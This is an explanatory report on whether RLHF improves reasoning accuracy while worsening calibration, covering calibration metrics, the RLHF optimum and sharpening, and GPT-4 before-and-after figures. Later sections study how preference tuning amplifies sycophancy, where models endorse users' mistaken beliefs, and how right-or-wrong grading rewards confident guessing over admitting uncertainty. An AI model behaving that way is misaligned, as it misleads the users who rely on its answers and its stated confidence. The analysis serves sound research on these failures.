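# Does RLHF Improve Reasoning Accuracy While Worsening Calibration?

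## What the claim says and how it is measured

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train it further to make a usable assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and training shifts the model toward the kind of answer they prefer. A widespread claim is that RLHF makes models more accurate on tests of reasoning but less calibrated, meaning that a model's confidence in an answer becomes a poorer guide to whether the answer is right.

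Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) state the current version of the claim in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*: models trained only to predict text are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and later tuning hurts calibration "even when accuracy improves". They cite OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where the tuned GPT-4 was worse calibrated than the untuned one. But that report, the usual citation for the claim, does not show a gain in accuracy. The tuned and untuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI wrote that GPT-4's exam ability appears to come mainly from its initial training on text. Newer official figures are scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

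Another question is whether tuning adds human-like biases to a model or removes them. These are systematic errors that people also make, in the same direction and under the same conditions, such as giving the tempting wrong answer to a puzzle in the Cognitive Reflection Test. Overconfidence, which is also common in people, often comes up in this debate.

### From base model to assistant

Training starts by teaching a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text but does not necessarily answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with more questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the start of a sentence about the US president in 2006, it produced George W. Bush's name,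 then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law, and some facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base model, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The base model had the right name too. Some of what a test records as better reasoning after tuning may only be the model now giving an answer that a grader can mark. Lambert uses the term "elicitation theory" for the general idea that later training mostly draws out ability already present in the base model. He expects it to hold for light tuning but not for the heavy reinforcement learning behind the newest models.

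Developers usually begin adapting a base model with instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect example answers to instructions and train the model to imitate them. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but it is trained only on predicting the answers, not the user's instructions.

RLHF in its classic form comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, a tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for instruction tuning. On a set of 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked several model outputs from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Then, on 31,000 prompts, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm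 named PPO adjusted the language model to score higher. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage. The second term penalizes $\pi$ for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term rewards the model for probabilities that match its accuracy.

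Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of data but no reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO together make up preference tuning.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is a training stage that uses no rater. The model earns a reward only if a check confirms its answer, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. This kind of training, on a much larger scale, produced the reasoning models that write long chains of steps before they answer.

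People often use "RLHF" to mean all of these post-training stages. Lambert writes that the term "colloquially has become synonymous with multiple overlapping approaches". OpenAI's report on GPT-4 compares a base model with an "RLHF model" and doesn't describe the stages in between. The Tülu 3 results show why scores from the intermediate stages are needed. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the 405B model scored 63.4% after instruction tuning, 59.9% after DPO and 67.3% after RLVR. Anyone who compared only the first and last scores would find a gain of about four points and might well credit it to RLHF, even though DPO, the stage that used preferences, lowered the score by 3.5 points. This pattern is not general, since DPO added half a point on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

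Several developers now train separate specialist models, each with its own instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and then train one final model to imitate them all. Kimi K3 had nine such specialists. Comparing such a final model with its base can show the overall effect of post-training, but it cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Calibration, and how to put a number on it

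Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Take 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8. If the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\hat{Y}=Y \mid \hat{P}=p\big)=p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

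Calibration is a property of a set of answers. Whether a single answer given with 80% confidence turns out to be right or wrong, the result doesn't show that the 80% was a mistake.

To measure calibration on a finite test, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers. A reliability diagram plots the result, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large dip may come from only a few questions.

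Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number and weights each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. A perfect score is zero. Because ECE uses absolute values, it doesn't show the direction of the error, so an underconfident model and an overconfident one can have the same score. The choice of bins also affects the result. A model can also score zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't distinguish likely correct answers from likely wrong ones.

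The Brier score is harder to game. It is the average squared gap between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat{p}_i-y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and the expected score is at its minimum only when the confidences match the true frequencies.

A user might also care about discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its overall level. Neither number isolates this. The standard measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so raising all of them by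 the same amount leaves it unchanged.

### Three models and a hundred questions

Suppose three imaginary models take the same test of 100 questions.

| Model | Right answers | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| B | 70 | 95% on every answer | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| C | 70 | 99% on each right answer, 85% on each wrong one | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1 |

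Model A's confidence equals its accuracy, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Model B answers ten more questions correctly, but it reports 95% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, so its ECE is 0.25. If A is a model before tuning and B is the same model afterward, tuning has improved accuracy and worsened calibration. Both can happen because accuracy measures how often the model is right, while calibration measures how closely its confidence matches its accuracy.

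When a model gives the same confidence $c$ to every answer and has accuracy $a$, its Brier score is $(c-a)^2 + a(1-a)$. This gives $0 + 0.24 = 0.24$ for A and $0.0625 + 0.21 \approx 0.27$ for B. B scores worse only because it is overconfident, which is easy to correct. Reading every "95%" from B as 70% lowers its ECE to 0 and its Brier score to 0.21.

Model C has the worst ECE of the three but is arguably the most useful. A user who accepts only its answers above 90% confidence gets all 70 right answers and none of the wrong ones. No rescaling could achieve this for A or B, because each gives the same confidence on every question. A rise in ECE after tuning therefore doesn't show whether the model's confidence has stopped separating right answers from wrong ones or still separates them but on an inflated scale.

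Accuracy and calibration also diverge in real models. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training on one part of its objective alone gave 90% accuracy with poor calibration, while training on the other part alone gave near-zero ECE and 25% accuracy, close to random guessing. In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) saw something similar without trying to cause it. They tested the Pythia family, eight base models of different sizes, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. All eight scored only slightly above chance, yet ECE fell steadily from the smallest model to the largest because the larger models were less confident, which better matched their low accuracy.

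### Where the confidence figure comes from

Every formula above takes a confidence as given, and there are at least three ways to get one from a language model.

The answer probability comes from the model's output distribution. On a multiple-choice question, researchers read the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D at the answer position and rescale them to sum to 1. For a longer answer, they multiply the probabilities of its tokens, usually with a correction for length. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, either a number or a phrase such as "I think". Researchers can measure agreement among repeated samples from the replies alone. If eight of ten replies to the same question give the same answer, the confidence is 80%. As *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (2023) explains, this method assumes that an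 unsure model gives varied answers, and it takes a lot of computation.

Tuning can appear to improve or worsen calibration in the same models on the same questions, depending on how confidence is measured. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions from five model families, 23 variants in all, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Instruction tuning generally improved discrimination and worsened calibration when confidence was measured by answer probability or by agreement among ten samples, but it improved calibration when the models stated their confidence. The researchers' explanation for this improvement is that stating a confidence requires a model to follow instructions and produce output in a set format. The models sometimes stated confidences below 25% on questions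 with four options, although a random guess would be correct 25% of the time.

Even a single measure can give different results depending on the text that precedes the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and the model's stated confidence in it fixed, and changed only the preceding text when they measured the answer's probability. They tested five instruction-tuned models on four question sets. The answers had an average probability of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them, which also asked for a confidence. The mean ECE barely changed, from 0.309 to 0.308, because underconfidence was replaced by overconfidence of about the same size, but AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the change of context reversed whether answer probability or stated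 confidence had the lower ECE.

Most evidence that tuning damages calibration concerns answer probabilities. Chatbot users normally see only the text of the reply, so stated confidence is the relevant measure for them. Results for one measure do not carry over to the other.

### Does tuning remove human errors or add them?

There are two rival accounts of what tuning does to human-like bias. According to the error-removal account, the base model learns misconceptions from human-written text, because predicting such text well means repeating a popular myth wherever a person would have. Tuning then favors the correct answer over the popular one. InstructGPT fits this account fairly well. Ouyang and colleagues found that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied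 text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. However, it did not do significantly better on two tests of social bias.

On the rater-error account, tuning introduces new errors because the people who judge the answers have biases and the model learns to satisfy them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their labelers and researchers. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists biases from the psychological literature that could affect raters, but without measured effects. These include tendencies to agree and to favor one's own views, which might lead raters to reward flattery. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) provides firmer evidence. It collects studies in which raters preferred longer answers and answers that agreed with them, and one in which RLHF greatly amplified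 a slight bias toward longer answers in the preference data.

Tuning can also add errors that do not come from the raters. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of preference models, the class that includes reward models, with those of people. Across the biases it tested, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations. A language model trained on such a reward may learn a fault that most raters would have marked down.

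If tuning removes a bias, the bias should be strong in the base model and weaker afterwards. If raters introduce the bias, it should be weak in the base model, grow during preference tuning, and appear in the raters' own choices. Both accounts could be true of the same model, for different biases.

Overconfidence can arise without human raters, so finding it in tuned models does not by itself establish the rater-error account, even though people are prone to it too. Guo and colleagues studied networks that classify images. A small network of an older design had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. They explain that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training reduces the loss by raising its confidence in them. In one run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27%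 while the probabilities got worse. This matches the RLHF claim of higher accuracy with poorer calibration, but the network received no human feedback on its answers.

Reinforcement learning can itself make a model miscalibrated. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes a quick check on an RLHF model that at first appeared very miscalibrated, and attributes this to RLHF training concentrating probability on whatever behavior earns the most reward. Raising the temperature, a number that flattens a model's output distribution when it is above 1, to 2.5 largely fixed calibration on several different tests. Because changing one number mostly undid the error, it looks more like a general sharpening of the distribution than a habit copied from people.

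RLVR offers a cleaner test because its reward depends only on correctness, but the results so far are mixed. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), RLVR substantially worsened calibration on tasks unlike those in training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found lower ECE and higher AUROC in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning than in counterparts with only instruction tuning. The first result shows that overconfidence can grow without raters, but the second shows that reinforcement learning does not always produce it.

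Models may overstate their confidence because they imitate how people express certainty, a possibility mentioned in the review of earlier work in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). A model could learn this from ordinary text rather than from raters. The most direct evidence for the rater-error account is in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), which found that reward models favor responses with high stated confidence regardless of quality. Preference tuning could therefore make models overconfident, but showing that the raters had the same preference would take data on their own choices.

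## What theory predicts when a model is tuned for reward

During its initial training, a language model pays a penalty for every token of text. If it gave the token that actually came next a probability of $q$, the penalty is $-\log q$, known as log loss or cross-entropy. Suppose a certain kind of sentence continues with "yes" 60% of the time and "no" otherwise. A model that gives "yes" a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

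$$-0.6\log q-0.4\log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at exactly $q=0.6$. With natural logarithms the loss there is 0.67, while at $q=0.9$ it is 0.98. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if reporting the true frequency gives the best expected score and every other report does worse. Log loss is strictly proper, and so is the Brier score.

Now suppose the model earns one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. If it answers "yes" with probability $q$, its expected score is $0.6q+0.4(1-q)$. This increases with $q$, so the best policy is to answer "yes" every time, with 100% confidence and 60% accuracy. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) makes the argument for any number of answers. The expected score is linear in the answer probabilities, so it is maximized by giving one answer all the probability, and the paper concludes that overconfidence is built into RLVR.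 *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) also predicts overconfidence from a reward of 1 or 0, because such a reward targets accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule.

Log loss rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. If 70% of the passages that raise a question repeat a popular error, the model minimizes its loss by giving that error a probability of 70%. A low loss on the training data also doesn't guarantee calibration on new data. Guo and colleagues studied image classifiers that were trained on log loss and were still overconfident.

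### From tokens to whole answers

Calibration on the next token is enough for a multiple-choice question, where one letter is the whole answer. It is weak evidence of calibration on an open question, because "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) worked out when a base model should be calibrated over meanings. They measured confidence by how often repeated samples agreed, counting different wordings of the same answer as one answer.

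Their argument starts from a theorem about log loss. It states that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when it cannot reduce its loss by adjusting the probability of its most common answer, with the adjustment chosen separately for each level of this confidence. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every wording of that answer by $e^{\tau}$ and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose that on questions where the confidence is 70%, the most common answer is right only 60% of the time. At $\tau=0$ the slope of the expected loss is confidence minus accuracy, here $0.7-0.6=0.1$, so a slightly negative $\tau$, which makes the answer less likely, lowers the loss. The slope is zero only when confidence and accuracy match. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use a similar rescaling argument to explain why base models tend to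 be calibrated, though only for a weaker notion of calibration with a single probability threshold.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that initial training finds every improvement that is easy for the network to learn, though they have only partial proofs of this. Language models are good candidates for meeting the assumption because developers watch the loss on unseen text and stop training before it rises. People who train image classifiers often continue as long as the error rate falls, even if the loss on new images is rising, which may be why those networks are sometimes so overconfident.

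The adjustment is easy to learn when a model can estimate how likely its own answers are. A language model writes one token at a time, so making all "Paris" answers less likely means changing the probabilities of the first token. That requires estimating how likely a "Paris" answer is before any of it is written. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, given such estimates at each point in the answer, a small additional circuit can compute the adjusted probabilities. They therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated over meanings if the network can estimate the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't identify the right answer.

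Step-by-step reasoning removes this condition. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem depends on steps the model hasn't written yet, so the model usually can't predict it from the question. The theory then gives no reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't predict the direction of the error. The model may be underconfident. For example, if 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different wrong ones, confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is right. Nakkiran and colleagues describe this pattern in base models that reason through school arithmetic.

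Training on a loss that is not proper removes the other condition. Instruction tuning keeps the log loss, so calibration can survive it. RLHF, DPO and RLVR do not, and Nakkiran and colleagues see no reason to expect calibration after them, although their theory doesn't rule it out. (Their comparison of related models fits: the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the one with only instruction tuning.)

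The theory covers confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers, not confidence the model states. It also applies only when the test questions resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find base models miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The prediction is therefore weakest for the questions most relevant to the debate about human-like bias.

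### The optimum of the RLHF objective

Losing a reason to be calibrated is not the same as becoming overconfident. To predict a direction, it helps to solve the RLHF objective, which is reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the starting model. For a single prompt, both terms fit into one sum over the possible answers $y$:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}
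=-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The product in the last denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it need not sum to 1. Call its sum $Z$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then equals $\beta\log Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Training can't change $Z$, which depends only on the starting model and the reward. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this derivation and introduces DPO, which has the same optimum if its assumptions about how people express preferences hold.

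The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.5$, if one answer's reward is one point higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4. This factor grows as the penalty weight $\beta$ shrinks. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the answer with the highest reward. An answer with zero probability before tuning still has zero probability afterward, so this ideal form of tuning only reweights what the base model could already produce. This is close to the elicitation theory that Lambert describes.

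### How sharpening produces both halves of the claim

Suppose the reward rises with the logarithm of the old probability, $r(y)=\alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$. Substituting this into the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}.$$

Any positive $\alpha$ makes the exponent greater than 1, which makes likely answers more likely and unlikely ones rarer. This is sharpening.

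Suppose a calibrated model assigns probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 to the four options on each of a large set of questions. Its top option is then right on 60% of the questions, its second on 20%, and each of the other two on 10%. With $\alpha=1.5\beta$, the exponent is 2.5. Raising the four probabilities to that power and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01.

| Measure | Before | After |
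|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a sampled answer | 42% | 57% |
| Accuracy of the top answer | 60% | 60% |
| Confidence in the top answer | 60% | 92% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.32 |
| Average log loss | 1.09 | 1.53 |

The 42% is $0.6^2+0.2^2+0.1^2+0.1^2$, the chance that an answer drawn from the model's probabilities is right. After sharpening, the model picks its top option far more often, and that option is usually right, so sampled accuracy rises by 15 points. Sharpening has made the sampled answers more accurate and the model's confidence much too high, as the popular claim about RLHF describes, without teaching the model anything about the questions.

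Pure sharpening cannot improve accuracy if the tester always takes the model's most likely answer, so a gain on that measure needs another explanation, such as new knowledge or a better answer format. If sharpening raised each probability to the power 2.5, sampling at a temperature of 2.5 reverses it and restores the original distribution exactly. The same temperature largely repaired the RLHF model's calibration in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. On questions with two options, sharpening also preserves the order of the confidences, so AUROC doesn't change.

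Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that a reward can rise with the old probability because of how people rate text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like familiar text and to judge text that is easy to process as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues looked for this tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset with human ratings of both correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the reply that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimated $\alpha$ was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5 Base.

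With $\alpha$ at 0.6, a $\beta$ of 0.4 would give the exponent of 2.5 in the example, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 would give 7. These exponents are rough illustrations, since Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per token of whole replies, not the probabilities of exam options. They also derive pure sharpening only for answers of equal merit, such as several decent jokes about coffee. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* offers a possible link to exams, proposing that preference tuning trains a model to favor one answer in a pair more strongly than the raters did, and that this tendency carries over to the letters A to D, whether or not the favored letter is correct. If either account is right, overconfidence can come from the raters even if none of them cares how confident an answer sounds.

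Sharpening can also happen without raters. The earlier questions, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, show this when the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If the network can't tell these questions apart, it can respond only to each option's average reward, which equals the option's old probability because the model was calibrated. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimum gives the top option a probability of about 79%. As $\beta$ approaches zero, that probability approaches 100%, but the option is still correct only 60% of the time. A real network can tell many questions apart and learns from the reward which answers are right, so some of its added confidence is justified.

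The optimum is not always more concentrated than the starting model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that whether it is more concentrated than the human responses it should match depends on the reward, the starting model and those responses. A real network also may not reach the optimum. With a reward for correctness and a very small $\beta$, the exact solution keeps all correct answers in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if the network can't represent that solution, training drifts toward a few correct answers. The formula can then underestimate how much variety is lost.

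*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* proposes an accuracy threshold above which a model cannot have zero expected calibration error (ECE). But the threshold is defined as the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model of the same kind can reach, so it describes the limits of a network and its training. Calibration itself does not limit accuracy, since rescaling a model's confidence can correct overconfidence without changing any answers.

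### Raters who spot an error and raters who share it

Sharpening makes errors more likely when the popular answer is wrong, as it is in cases of human-like bias. Suppose the base model gives 30% to a correct but counterintuitive answer and 70% to a popular wrong one. Sharpening with the exponent of 2.5 cuts the correct answer's probability to 11%, even though no rater has considered the question. The same change raised average accuracy in the earlier example, where the popular answer was usually right.

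Now let raters judge it. The answer they favor gets a reward of 1 and the other gets 0, with $\beta=0.5$. If they spot the error, the correct answer rises to

$$\frac{0.3\,e^{2}}{0.3\,e^{2}+0.7}\approx 0.76.$$

If they share the error, it falls to

$$\frac{0.3}{0.3+0.7\,e^{2}}\approx 0.05.$$

The same training method removes a bias that raters can see and entrenches one that they share, so theory alone can't settle whether RLHF makes a model's errors more or less human-like.

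The size of the reward difference matters too. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry assumption that the difference in reward between two answers equals the log-odds that a rater prefers one to the other. A difference of 1 means that raters choose the favored answer 73% of the time. Raters who share the error would prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time, but the tuned model would give it 95% of the time. The starting model's preferences can also outweigh the raters'. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the penalty for moving away from the starting model carries its preferences into the tuned model. At $\beta=1$, if raters chose the correct answer 60% of the time, tuning would raise its probability from 30% to only 39%. At $\beta=0.5$, a reward difference of about 0.42 in favor of the correct answer makes the two answers equally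 likely, which leaves the model less concentrated than before.

A theorem by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, covers behavior of any kind. Tuning to the optimum makes a behavior more common exactly when, among the starting model's answers, it is positively correlated with $e^{r/\beta}$. If a share $p$ of answers show the behavior, the change in that share is

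$$\frac{p(1-p)}{Z}\,(m_1-m_0),$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over answers with and without it. For the raters who spot the error this gives $0.21\times 6.39/2.92\approx 0.46$, the rise from 30% to 76%. The averages are over an exponential, so when $\beta$ is small a few answers with exceptionally high rewards can decide the direction, even if the behavior earns less on average.

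The researchers applied this to sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, agreement scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more replies, the chosen reply became more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the others.

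The source of the bias in a reward is harder to establish. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. They conjecture that the second effect is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. Their analysis assumes unlimited preference data and exact optimization. The two-answer example also treats each question separately, whereas a real network that learns to reject one popular error may get better or worse at other questions.

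The same arithmetic applies to how a model words its confidence. If a base model is equally likely to hedge an answer or state it flatly, and the flat version earns one extra point of reward, then at $\beta=0.5$ the tuned model states it flatly 88% of the time, whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

When a model can also decline to answer, users do not always want calibration. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated base model must produce some falsehoods. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the model to invent at least 20% of birthdays, because such facts follow no pattern it could learn. A tuned model that replied "I don't know" would make fewer errors but be less calibrated in their sense, which compares the model's distribution over texts with that of the training data.

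Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages models from saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, then an answer with probability $c$ of being right has an expected score of $c$, so guessing never does worse than abstaining, however small $c$ is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know". They repeat the argument in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature* in 2026.

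They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. The expected score of an answer is then

$$c-(1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only if $c$ is greater than $t$. This puts a price on the overconfidence in the sharpening example. With $t=0.9$ a wrong answer costs nine points. The original model, at 60% confidence, should abstain. The sharpened model, going by its 92%, would answer and expect to gain 0.2 points per question. Since it is right only 60% of the time, it would lose 3.

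This argument covers whether a model should answer, but not how confident the answer should be. "Probably B, about 60% sure" earns the same mark as a flat "B", so right-or-wrong grading neither forces a model to exaggerate its confidence nor discourages it from doing so. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) observes that in RLVR, a correctness-only reward does nothing to discourage confidence in wrong answers. Some researchers therefore add a Brier penalty on stated confidence to the reward, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes.

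RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters prefer, not for benchmark scores. Benchmarks affect the model only to the extent that developers train for them or use them to choose between versions. If raters prefer an honest "I don't know" to a confident guess, the optimal policy shifts toward abstaining.

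## Developers' own comparisons before and after tuning

The claim that RLHF damages calibration goes back to measurements that OpenAI and Anthropic made on their own models in 2022 and 2023. These measurements require both the tuned model and its base model, so developers are best placed to make them.

### The GPT-4 calibration plot

OpenAI recorded the probability that GPT-4 gave to each of the letters A, B, C and D on a subset of the MMLU exam questions. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the base model, which is nearly perfect, and 0.074 after post-training.

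These figures are not comparable with most other published ECEs. The usual method uses only the model's confidence in its chosen answer. OpenAI's bins include all four options, so each question contributes four points, three of them for wrong options. A model that is accurate on the subject gives most wrong options a probability near zero, which puts those points close to the diagonal. Anthropic's 2022 study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, also plotted every option but computed ECE from only the most likely one.

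Pooling also forces a balance. The four probabilities sum to 1 and one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy over all the points are both exactly 25%, however overconfident the model is in its chosen answers. Any excess on the top options has to reappear as a shortfall on the others. Take the sharpened model from the earlier example, which gives its top option 92% and is right 60% of the time. Its ECE on the chosen answer is 0.32. With all options pooled, a quarter of the points are 32 percentage points too high and the rest are on average about 10.7 too low:

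$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{pooled}}=\tfrac14\times 0.32+\tfrac34\times 0.107\approx 0.16.$$

That is half the usual figure. If GPT-4's errors had this simple form, its calibration error of 0.074 would correspond to about 0.15 on the chosen answer. The conversion is rough because a real model's confidence in its top option varies from question to question.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023) measured the released GPT-4's confidence by the probability it gave its chosen answer. On medical questions where its confidence averaged 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT, was right only 55% of the time at the same confidence. Because these are two different released models, the gap between them does not show the effect of tuning. The results do put OpenAI's finding in proportion, since GPT-4 after post-training was only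 slightly overconfident when its confidence was high in a subject it knew well, and was much better calibrated than GPT-3.5.

The base model's 0.007 was measured in a favorable format. Anthropic's researchers found that their largest base models were well calibrated when questions came with lettered options, and better still with a few solved examples in the prompt. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" worsened both accuracy and calibration, and even the largest model chose that option too rarely. A base model's calibration therefore depends on the question format as well as on its training.

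OpenAI's plot also doesn't show which part of post-training worsened calibration. The tuned model's panel is labeled "model=ppo", after the algorithm that RLHF normally uses, but the comparison covers every change between the base model and the finished one. OpenAI mentions extra instruction-tuning data and a source of reward besides human feedback, classifiers built from GPT-4 itself that scored whether a reply refused harmful requests in the desired style and answered harmless ones.

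### Exam scores that barely moved

OpenAI ran the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams on GPT-4 before and after RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Scores on individual exams changed much more. The LSAT, the American law school admission test, rose from 67% to 72%, while AP Microeconomics, a high school exam, fell from 90% to 76.7%. Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15.

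Some of that scatter is probably chance, since a score near 80% on a 60-question exam has a standard error of about five points. Averaging over 28 exams cancels most of this noise. If every exam had 60 questions, the standard error of the difference between the two averages would be about 1.5 points, small enough to detect a general gain of five points.

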